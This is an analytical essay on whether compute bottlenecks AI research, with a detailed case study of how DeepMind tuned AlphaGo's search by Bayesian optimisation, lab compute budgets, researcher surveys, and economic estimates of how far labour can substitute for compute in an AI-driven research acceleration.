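Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. It reports that the average speedup rose from about threefold for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 to about 50-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. This is a large engineering improvement, but the starting program was deliberately easy to improve, unlike a frontier laboratory's own code. Anthropic also designed and ran the test itself.

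### Search as a use of compute

The academics' slowness to adopt better search supports Kythe, but the record at the frontier favours Shah more. Researchers developed muTransfer and fitted formulas where they could not run full-sized trials. But the GPT-3 result suggests that OpenAI missed a gain of up to twofold in one of its best-known models, since a search on tiny models later found better settings. The method used in that search did not exist in 2020, so OpenAI missed the gain because it lacked the knowledge, not because it refused to save compute.

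Better search also has limited benefits for a single large run. Once tuning uses only 7% as much compute as the final run, eliminating it would save 6.5% of the combined total. Further gains have to come from finding better settings, which usually requires more trials or larger stand-in models.

Hyperparameter search uses compute to improve performance, and enough compute can replace a clever method. In the 2020 challenge, random search would have matched the best algorithm if it had run 121 times as many trials. More compute also made clever methods worth developing. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* explains that people traditionally tuned hyperparameters by hand because they do well when only a few trials are possible, and that automatic search found better results once clusters and graphics processors allowed more trials.

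More efficient tuning may not reduce a laboratory's demand for compute. Suppose a fair test of a new design takes 50 small trials, and a better search method cuts this to five. A laboratory that was testing ten designs can now test them with a tenth of the compute, or test a hundred designs with the same amount. If Bob is right that most plausible designs fail, the laboratory has good reason to test the hundred, and a larger cluster would let it test more.

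## The case of AlphaGo: tuning by Bayesian optimisation

Shah's one example of careful tuning on a big problem was AlphaGo. The main record of that work is a short report by DeepMind staff, *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which describes the tuning as a routine part of the program's development. The team tuned 3 to 10 settings at a time, mainly those that control how AlphaGo looks ahead during a game. They paid little attention to training the neural networks, because they already had fairly reliable ways to tune networks and knew much less about tuning a game-playing search. The case therefore provides little evidence about learning rates and other training settings, which were the usual subject of the grid searches Kythe complained about.

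### What the settings control

AlphaGo chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how it works. A policy network, trained on games by strong human players, gives each legal move a probability P. The program then runs many simulations, each of which follows a path of moves down a growing tree of possible continuations. At every position on the path it takes the move with the highest value of

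Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far (between −1 and +1), n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant that someone has to choose.

Suppose the search has tried moves from a position 100 times. Move A has P = 0.4, 60 tries and an average result of 0.10, while move B has P = 0.2, 9 tries and an average of 0.05. With c = 5, A scores 0.43 and B scores 1.05, so the search explores B. With c = 0.1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so the search stays with A. The best c depends on how reliable the networks are and how long the search runs, and the only practical way to find it is to play games.

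At the end of each path, AlphaGo judges the position in two ways. A value network estimates directly who will win. A fast roll-out instead plays the game to its end with a crude move-picker and records the winner. The move-picker agrees with a human expert only 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the policy network, but needs 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo combines the two judgements as

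(1 − λ) × value network + λ × roll-out,

and adds the result to the averages of all the moves on the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often.

When AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, DeepMind used c = 5 and λ = 0.5. A move needed 40 visits before the position after it joined the search tree. These values look hand-picked. Chen and colleagues report that their hyperparameter search later found values very different from the hand-tuned ones.

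### What a trial cost

The team scored each candidate setting by having AlphaGo play against a version with fixed settings and counting the wins. They began with a grid search, varying one setting at a time and playing 1,000 games for each value. At 5 seconds per move, a game took about 20 minutes, and 1,000 games took about 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, which works out to 50 simultaneous games with 8 GPUs each. Testing five values for each of six settings requires 30 such tests, which take 8.3 days in total.

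A full grid over the same values has 5^6, or 15,625, combinations and would have taken about 12 years. Tuning the search one setting at a time would have taken 8.3 days, or about 3,300 GPU-days. That is more than twice the 1,450 GPU-days DeepMind used to train the networks described in 2016, not counting the self-play games that supplied training data.

Chen and colleagues switched to Bayesian optimisation with the expected-improvement rule and played only 50 games per trial. This cut the compute for each trial by a factor of 20, so 400 GPUs could finish one in about 20 minutes. They expected a few hundred trials to be enough to find a good setting, and 300 would take a little over four days.

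Fewer games make each result noisier. The standard error of a win rate p after N games is

√(p(1 − p)/N),

which near 50% is 7.1 percentage points for 50 games and 1.6 for 1,000. With 50 games, a setting that wins 57% of the time is hard to tell from one that wins half. If 300 trials all had a true win rate of 50%, the luckiest would probably score about 70%.

The Gaussian process reduces this problem by combining trials. Twenty trials with nearly the same settings total 1,000 games, so they are about as informative as one long test. Chen and colleagues also gave the model each trial's standard error. They kept this error at or above about 2 percentage points, because the formula gives zero for a trial with 50 wins out of 50, and the model would have treated a lucky result as exact. At the end, they chose the setting with the highest predicted win rate instead of the highest observed one.

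### The gains, and two accounts of 66.5%

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Tuning the search in two design rounds before the match raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other. A win rate p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) Elo points, so the gains were 94 and 103 points. The team passed the improved settings on to the developers of the next version, so the gains accumulated.

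DeepMind later rated the version that played Fan Hui at 3,144 and the version that played Lee Sedol at 3,739. If both design rounds fell between the two matches, the 197 points they added make up about a third of the rise. That share is rough because a gain against a near-copy of the program may not carry over fully to other opponents.

Tuning produced the largest gains in the players that DeepMind used to generate training data for its networks. These players played against themselves with very little time per move, for example 0.25 seconds. Tuning improved four versions by 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo points. A 300-point lead means winning about 85% of games. Part of the gain probably came from replacing settings that were poorly suited to such short searches. The best settings differed greatly from those for normal play, and the team had little experience to guide them.

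Improving the fast players also saves compute more often than improving the match player, because the saving applies to every game in the data set. At 0.25 seconds per move, a 240-move game takes a minute. DeepMind trained the 2016 value network on 30 million self-play games. Playing that many games at this speed would take 500,000 machine-hours, and a player that needed twice as long per move to reach the same strength would take a million. This is only an illustration, because Chen and colleagues don't report how large the fast players' data sets were.

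"Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo" reports in its abstract that tuning the latest AlphaGo before the Lee Sedol match raised its win rate from 50% to 66.5%, a gain of 119 Elo points. In the body, the 66.5% appears only as the result of tuning a formula for how long to think about each move, measured against a version of AlphaGo that spent a fixed 30 seconds on every move. Someone who read only the abstract would probably attribute the gain to tuning the search as a whole.

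The comparison may also have given the tuned player more compute. A 20-minute game at 5 seconds per move has about 240 moves, or 120 for each side. At 30 seconds each, those 120 moves take one hour, but the match rules allowed each player two hours plus some overtime. The formula divides up the time remaining, so a player using it could have used the second hour too. Chen and colleagues don't say how much time either side used, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using more time rather than dividing it better between moves.

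### Settings that have to change together

Early versions of AlphaGo gave roll-outs the same weight throughout a game. Chen and colleagues replaced this constant with a formula that let the weight r change with the move number m. Leaving out a term for how often the search had visited a position, which tuning later set to zero, the formula is

r(m) = σ(σ⁻¹(r₀) + a × m),

where r₀ is the weight at the start of the game, a controls how fast it changes, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps it between 0 and 1.

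The team had tried to tune r₀ and a by hand and failed. The trials showed that this was because the good combinations lay along a narrow ridge, where r was always about 0.48 at move 150. Self-play games were usually decided between moves 150 and 200, so the weight at that stage mattered most.

Suppose r is the weight on roll-outs and a developer starts on the ridge with r₀ = 0.30 and a = 0.0051. If the developer lowers r₀ to 0.20 without changing a, the weight at move 150 falls from 0.48 to 0.35 and the program plays worse. To test r₀ = 0.20 fairly, the developer would also have to raise a to about 0.0087. Someone who changes one setting at a time would conclude that 0.30 is best, even if a better combination exists further along the ridge.

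After seeing the ridge, the team rewrote the formula so that one setting gave the weight at move 150 and the other gave the slope around that point. This made the two settings independent and easy for the optimiser to tune. The best version relied more on the value network early in the game and more on roll-outs near the end, when little of the game is left to play out. People contributed a good deal to this result, because the researchers recognised what the good combinations found by the optimiser had in common.

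The grid search that DeepMind tried first has the same problem. Chen and colleagues report that some of the best values could not be found by changing one setting at a time, or in some cases even two. The 8.3-day grid search might therefore have missed them no matter how many games the team played.

### New chips and the end of roll-outs

When DeepMind moved AlphaGo from GPUs to its faster TPUs, the program became much stronger. The change also shifted the best values of existing settings and added new settings for dividing the search among chips. Retuning brought further large gains, though Chen and colleagues give no figures. The team had to retune the program to get the full benefit of the new chips, so better hardware and better tuning were not simply substitutes here.

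Tuning also contributed to a change in design. In 2015 roll-outs were very useful. Silver and colleagues rated single-machine AlphaGo at 2,890 with both roll-outs and the value network, 2,416 with roll-outs alone and 2,177 with the value network alone. But as the program developed, each round of tuning put more weight on the value network. This eventually led the team to drop roll-outs, and AlphaGo Zero had none.

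Removing the roll-outs made the program more general, because the roll-out policy relied on small patterns of stones and a few hand-written features that encoded common sense about Go. The value network had learned to evaluate positions from games and still improved with better training data. So a search over settings helped the team discover that one piece of domain knowledge was no longer worth keeping.

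Roll-outs can still help before the value network has learned much. *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (2020) tested this by adding them back to AlphaZero-style training on small boards. In 6-by-6 Connect Four, every version with the added techniques ended up stronger than the ordinary one. In 6-by-6 Othello, roll-outs alone made little difference, but a mixture of roll-outs, another search technique and the network's own estimate produced the strongest player. DeepMind was right to drop roll-outs from a program with a strong value network, but dropping them may be wrong early in training or on a small budget.

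### How much compute the gains were worth

To convert these gains into compute, we need to know how many Elo points a tenfold increase in compute adds. Published figures differ by more than a factor of four.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points until play was close to perfect. This had the same effect as increasing the compute used during play about 15-fold, so a tenfold increase in search was worth roughly 425 points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the gain from each tenfold increase in training compute was the same on all of Jones's board sizes. The largest was 9 by 9, however, while AlphaGo played on a 19-by-19 board.

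Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of relation in Connect Four and Pentago. The two games had similar slopes, but these differed from Hex's, so the figure of 500 does not hold for all board games.

AlphaGo's own hardware tests imply much less. The 2016 paper rates it at 2,890 with 8 GPUs and 48 CPUs, and at 3,140 with 176 GPUs and 1,202 CPUs. That is a gain of 250 points from 22 times as many GPUs, or 186 per tenfold increase. The figures in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* imply that raising KataGo's search from 8 to 512 simulations per move added about 1,440 points, or nearly 800 per tenfold increase.

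The table uses these slopes and the 246 points that Thompson and colleagues found for Go programs since 1990. The last two columns show how many times more compute would have given the same improvement.

| Basis for the conversion | Elo per tenfold compute | Both search rounds, 197 points | Best fast player, 300 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, number of GPUs | 186 | 11 | 41 |
| Go programs since 1990 | 246 | 6.3 | 17 |
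| Hex, training compute | 500 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| KataGo, simulations per move | about 800 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The first row comes from the same program at nearly the same time, and on that basis the two rounds of tuning improved AlphaGo as much as 11 times the hardware would have. The figure is this high partly because adding machines helped AlphaGo so little. Going from 176 to 280 GPUs added only 28 points. When many simulations run at once, each has to choose its path before the others have finished, so it can't use their results. KataGo's figure is based on simulations instead of machines, so it leaves out most of this loss.

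The same gain in strength is therefore equivalent to a larger increase in compute when extra compute improves play less. If AlphaGo needed 11 times the hardware to match the gain from tuning a few settings, then hardware was not the main limit on its play at that point. This is weaker evidence about training, where more compute could still have produced better networks.

The conversions are also valid only if the slopes hold over the whole range. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimates that tree search can trade training compute for compute during play over at most about 1.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 40, and that this range shrinks towards zero as play approaches perfection. A 41-fold saving for the fast player is therefore at the edge of what is plausible. Using ratings also means assuming that a program which beats one opponent by a wide margin will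 do correspondingly well against others. The adversarial programs that beat KataGo show that this assumption can fail badly, and DeepMind measured AlphaGo's tuning gains only against versions of AlphaGo.

### What the missing comparison could change

Chen and colleagues did not run a random search for comparison, so their results show that tuning helped but not that Bayesian optimisation was necessary. Much of the saving came from playing 50 games per trial instead of 1,000, and a random search could have done the same.

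DeepMind could have run such a control with 30,000 games, the number its one-at-a-time grid required. A random search could have tried 300 combinations of settings for 50 games each and then played 1,000 more games with each of the best 15. Suppose one of the 300 had a true win rate of 64% and all the others were as good as the hand-tuned version. The good one would reach the second stage about two times in three, and more often if most of the others were worse. It is uncertain whether 300 random draws would include such a good combination. With ten settings that depend on one another, good combinations may be so rare that a random search would need thousands of trials.

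The report also doesn't give the number of trials for each task, or the number of new games, if any, the team played to confirm the final win rates. Chen and colleagues present their results as tasks where the method proved fruitful, so readers don't learn how often it failed. They all worked at DeepMind, and outsiders would need AlphaGo and a few hundred GPUs to rerun the experiments.

*Bayesian optimization for backpropagation in Monte-Carlo tree search* (Li and Lim, 2020) reports a smaller test from outside DeepMind. Li and Lim used the same software, Spearmint, to tune how a Go program averages the results of its simulations. They played 400 games per trial and another 1,000 to test the best settings. On a 9-by-9 board, the top two settings won 53.1% and 54.5% of games against ordinary tree search, and on the full board they won 56.0% and 54.3%.

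Li and Lim also tested simpler rules that give more weight to recent simulations, and one won 56.9% of its games on the full board. The tuned rule won 56.0%, which is no better given the standard error of 1.6 points. They had tuned only on the small board, so this is only weak evidence against Bayesian optimisation. It does show that beating the standard program is little evidence that a simpler search would have done worse. They also did not compare their method with random search.

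*Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for AlphaZero-Like Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers the training settings that Chen and colleagues mostly left alone. It varied 12 settings on 6-by-6 Othello and found training highly sensitive to them. Each run took two to three days on one GPU, and the researchers had enough compute for only one run per value in this part of the study, so some of the differences may be noise. They think few people had studied these settings because it takes too much compute. DeepMind may have had good rules for tuning its networks, but outsiders had few published results to learn from.

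More compute can make up for some bad settings. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared AlphaZero training on 9-by-9 Go with different numbers of simulations per move and the same total budget. With 8 simulations the program won 69% of its evaluation games, and with 64 only 15%. After the researchers extended training to 4.8 billion simulator evaluations, the win rates were 86% and 72%, so most of the gap had closed. But with only 2 simulations, the win rate stayed at 18%. The best number of simulations also rose from 8 to 16 with the larger budget, so short runs would have given the wrong value here too.

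AlphaGo supports Shah's expectation that people working on a big problem would look for something better than a grid. But DeepMind tried a grid first, even though each game took 20 minutes, and changed its method only after working out how much compute the grid would need. The team replaced the grid because they were short of compute, even with 400 GPUs available, so starting with one did not mean they had compute to spare, although Kythe would have read it that way.

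## Laboratory budgets, surveys and economic estimates: can researchers replace compute?

Tuning AlphaGo took a lot of compute, and today's laboratories use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. It is harder to tell whether more researchers could do that work with fewer machines, and economists have only recently tried to estimate how far they could.

### How laboratories divide their research compute

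*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. In January 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), listed in Hong Kong and disclosed their spending on research compute, which allowed a comparison with OpenAI.

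| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The two Chinese totals come from the companies' own documents, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour,

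where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that training achieves. They assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions a run of 10^24 FLOP costs anything from $1.2 million to $5.6 million, so the shares are rough. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a guess about its video model, Hailuo. Without the Hailuo models it drops to 12.2%.

These are shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If OpenAI's experiments did half as much arithmetic per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the arithmetic.

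Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax's spending fits this expectation and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to confirm or reject it.

The split fits the view of Bob, the imaginary researcher for whom progress consists of ruling out bad ideas. OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar of final training, so it needed compute mainly to find out what to train and how. But not all of that spending went to testing new ideas. *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 Interconnects essay by the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert, says most compute at the top laboratories goes to "hillclimbing on fairly known gains for the next model", which is closer to engineering than to Bob's search among untried methods.

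A large share of the budget does not prove that an input is a bottleneck, but Cunningham and colleagues use a rule from economics to estimate how much research effort depends on each input. If a laboratory does its research at the lowest possible cost, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute made up the rest, 1% more compute would raise research effort by about 0.67%, and 1% more labour would raise it by about 0.33%.

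By that measure, compute is the bottleneck when we compare equal percentage increases in each input. Neither input is the bottleneck when we compare equal increases in spending, because a laboratory that minimises its costs already divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of research. The rule assumes that laboratories can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. If a chip shortage prevents this, another chip is worth more to a laboratory than its price, and the budget share understates how much compute matters.

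### The compute behind past innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop algorithmic innovations. From the documentation of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on, he listed 36 innovations used in pre-training. For each one, he added up, where he could, the compute for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it.

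Barnett puts the Transformer paper at 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about five times the figure on OpenAI's chart, because his total includes the variants trained for comparison as well as the main model. An H100 running at full speed could do that much arithmetic in eleven hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of compute. Several of these compute the same result more efficiently, so researchers can check that they work without training a whole model. Some still need a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's training across many processors, took almost no total compute, but its developers used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

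Barnett then asked how many of the innovations people could have developed under a limit on compute. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s, the hardware people now use for the GPT-2 speed contest. He thinks these figures overstate the effect of a limit, since researchers could have run smaller experiments or used their machines for longer.

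This is good evidence against the strict claim that nobody can make progress without more compute, but weaker evidence about what limits a frontier laboratory, because the list contains only ideas that worked. Bob would want to count the failures too, but they may not add much if each one fails in a small test. A hundred ideas that each took as much compute as the Transformer paper would use 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of Grok 4's training run. The larger omission is probably follow-up work, because a laboratory has to check that an idea still works on big models before risking an expensive run on it, and Barnett counts such tests only if they appear in the original paper. He also couldn't include innovations that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret.

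Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the total compute used in experiments per innovation rose 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation in this group will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a compute limit at GPT-2's level would then stop far more than half of new work. But compute for frontier training runs grew faster, at 4- to 5-fold a year, so the experiments became smaller relative to the models that used the resulting ideas.

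### What researchers said in 2022

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what held their work back. The title of its 2023 report, *The Main Resource Is the Human*, gives the main finding. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) describe the survey in full in *Resource Democratization*. They compiled a list of about 31,000 people, mostly authors at leading AI conferences and journals. In the spring and summer of 2022, 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it, together less than 2% of the list. Two thirds of those who finished worked at universities and 29% in industry.

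The survey asked respondents about the project that had contributed most to their field. Of these respondents, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or programmers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the past two years. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason.

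The same people gave compute more credit when asked about the whole field. Of these, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the past decade, against 47% for data, 32% for more researchers and 31% for better algorithms. For the next decade, better algorithms led with 53% and compute fell to 40%. The answers about the past are consistent if most researchers work on problems that need little compute, while the field's best-known results need a lot.

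Researchers also choose projects that fit the compute they have. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who never starts a project that needs 10,000 GPUs can't abandon it for lack of them, so asking about abandoned projects will make compute look less scarce than it is.

The exception matters most for Shah's claim. People who had used more compute on their largest project worried more about having enough in future, and academics who had used a lot worried most. Those people were closest to the big unsolved problems, but Gelles and colleagues surveyed too few of them to draw firm conclusions. The survey took place months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far fewer researchers worked on very large language models than do now.

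Cunningham and colleagues propose a better question for today's laboratories. They would ask research managers how much more progress they'd make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling either alone achieved little but doubling both achieved a lot, progress would depend on increasing them together. If doubling the researchers achieved nearly as much as doubling both, compute would hardly be a bottleneck.

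### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how readily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, a laboratory that minimizes the cost of its research will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much, and its spending on compute doubles relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, and its spending on compute falls relative to wages, because compute can do little of the researchers' work. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

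The same number determines how far extra researchers can get without extra compute. If K is compute, L is labour and both matter equally at the start, the usual formula for research effort is

F = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Start with K = L = 1, so that F is also 1, and add researchers while compute stays fixed.

| σ | F with 10 times the researchers | F with 1,000 times | Highest possible F |
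|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

At σ = 0, the formula becomes min(K, L), which is a bottleneck in the strict sense. At σ = 0.5, a laboratory gains a good deal from its first extra researchers, but adding researchers can at most double its research effort. Any value below 1 implies such a ceiling, so compute can be easy to replace in small amounts but impossible to replace in large ones. That would make the claim of the commenter who told Kythe that engineering substitutes for machines "up to a point" compatible with the view that a shortage of compute will eventually stop progress.

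### Two estimates from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If σ is 2, doubling that ratio should come with four times the compute per employee.

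They first estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. They then redefined the compute input as the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, measured as research compute divided by training compute, because informative experiments may have to grow as frontier models grow. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

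An invented example shows how the same facts can lead to both answers. Suppose that over several years the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and research compute per employee rises sixfold. Since 2^2.58 is about 6, σ is 2.58. Now suppose that frontier training runs also become six times as large. An experiment of that size then costs three times as much relative to wages (six times the compute at half the price), but the laboratory still runs the same number per employee, so σ is zero.

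The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be for a laboratory to learn something useful from it. The raw-compute version is right if researchers can learn all they need from experiments of a fixed size, and the other version is right if experiments have to grow with the frontier. Being able to learn from experiments a thousand times smaller than the frontier run doesn't settle this, because a thousandth of a growing run still grows. To keep experiments the same size, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs. Barnett's figures suggest a position in between, since the compute behind published innovations grew, but by less than the compute used in frontier training runs.

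Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They point out that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the equation should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. However, they think the raw-compute version has the better data.

The near-frontier version depends on the ratio of research compute spending to training spending, which nobody outside the companies knew. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent nine dollars on other research for each dollar of final training that year, though the two ratios may draw the line between research and training in different places. An error by the same factor everywhere would not affect σ, which depends only on changes. But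 a constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so only the number of employees varies in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot over time.

The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 2.58 is above 1 and 0.89 is below it. With a standard error of 0.10, the lower estimate is compatible with a value slightly above or below 1. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

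Whitfill and Wu are interested in σ because AI systems may soon do the research themselves. Such systems could multiply L many times while the stock of chips stays the same. If σ is below 1, F soon reaches its ceiling, and progress can then keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. They consider that implausible, because human researchers alone would then already produce runaway progress. If σ is above 1, runaway progress is possible.

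### When AI systems supply the research labour

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI systems would have to speed up AI research for progress to accelerate by itself, with no growth in compute or human staff. They multiply three numbers:

- *The return to research*, meaning the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1.
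- *The effect of AI on research*, meaning the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They have almost no direct evidence for this one.
- *The effect of efficiency on capability*. They take 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency, which is 15 points for a tenfold rise.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, so each extra point of capability would have to make AI research about 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

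To see how far away that is, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

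On these figures, each gain in AI capability leads to a further, smaller gain. One extra point of capability eventually produces another 0.56 of a point, which produces another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value may well be below 9%, though they expect that value to rise as models improve. The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's guess when it counts all stages of training, and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. So the finding that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining depends on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate range from 2-fold to 20-fold a year.

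Scarce experimental compute would weaken the loop, because a better AI system could propose and write more experiments than the laboratory could run. To estimate the effect using the formula for F, suppose AI acts like extra researchers, each point of capability now adds 9% to research effort, and labour then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, a further point of capability adds only about 1.6%. If σ is 2.58, it adds about 14%, which is close to the threshold. The effect of the same improvement in AI could therefore die out or come close to sustaining itself, depending on which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is more accurate.

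OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It could have used those chips for experiments, so it apparently expected to gain more from extra AI labour. This suggests that labour may have been in short supply. However, the share may have started out tiny, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that laboratories still spend much less on running coding models internally than on staff and experiments.

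Fixed compute might also change which methods researchers look for. Some of the most valuable past methods help mainly in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people may have found these methods *because* compute was growing, since researchers who expect to have only small machines have no reason to develop methods that need large ones and no way to test them. Under a lasting shortage, researchers might instead find methods that suit small runs. If so, judging from the past decade would lead us to overestimate how hard compute is to replace.

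### Doing more tasks, or doing them with less compute

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI's contribution to research into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The model treats the tasks as complements, with an elasticity of 0.61. If AI can do half of them, even unlimited AI labour raises research output no more than 5.9-fold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is 366-fold. But if AI learns to do more tasks without doing any of them with less compute, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more work, which leaves too little compute for each task. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

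For each, Tadepalli calculates a return that has to exceed 1. He estimates that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, based mainly on the fall in the compute models need to reach a given score on science questions. The number of research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year. The return is the ratio of these two rates on a logarithmic scale, which is 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes in half of its attempts. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45.

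Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from the ranges he considered plausible, and in 49% of draws both returns exceeded 1. He says this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, which is a firmer result.

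In this model, compute is used only to run the AI researchers. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out experimental and training compute, so the model can't be used to test whether either would limit progress. If experiments complement research labour and their number is fixed, they can only make the conditions harder to meet. He also counts only staff as research input. If research effort instead triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return on efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.84, which is too low to meet the conditions.

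### Does cheaper training reduce spending on compute?

All of these estimates assume a fixed amount of compute, but laboratories decide how much to buy. A new method that gets more out of each chip makes chips more valuable, so a laboratory may buy more of them. Economists call this a rebound. William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal in 1865, after coal use had risen as steam engines became more efficient.

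Whether it holds depends on the value of further capability. Suppose a discovery makes training ten times more efficient:

- A laboratory that only wants to match a fixed score can cut its compute to a tenth.
- If the value of a model grows with the logarithm of effective compute, the laboratory buys the same amount as before. Each 1% of extra compute adds the same value however efficient training is.
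- If the value grows with the square root of effective compute, the laboratory buys ten times as much.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, came close to the leading models with far less training compute than the largest runs of the time. The saving was smaller than a comparison of final runs suggests. If DeepSeek divided its research compute like the three companies in Denain and Wu's table, its total research compute cost between four and ten times as much as the final run. Even so, a competitor that only wanted to match existing models could by then spend much less.

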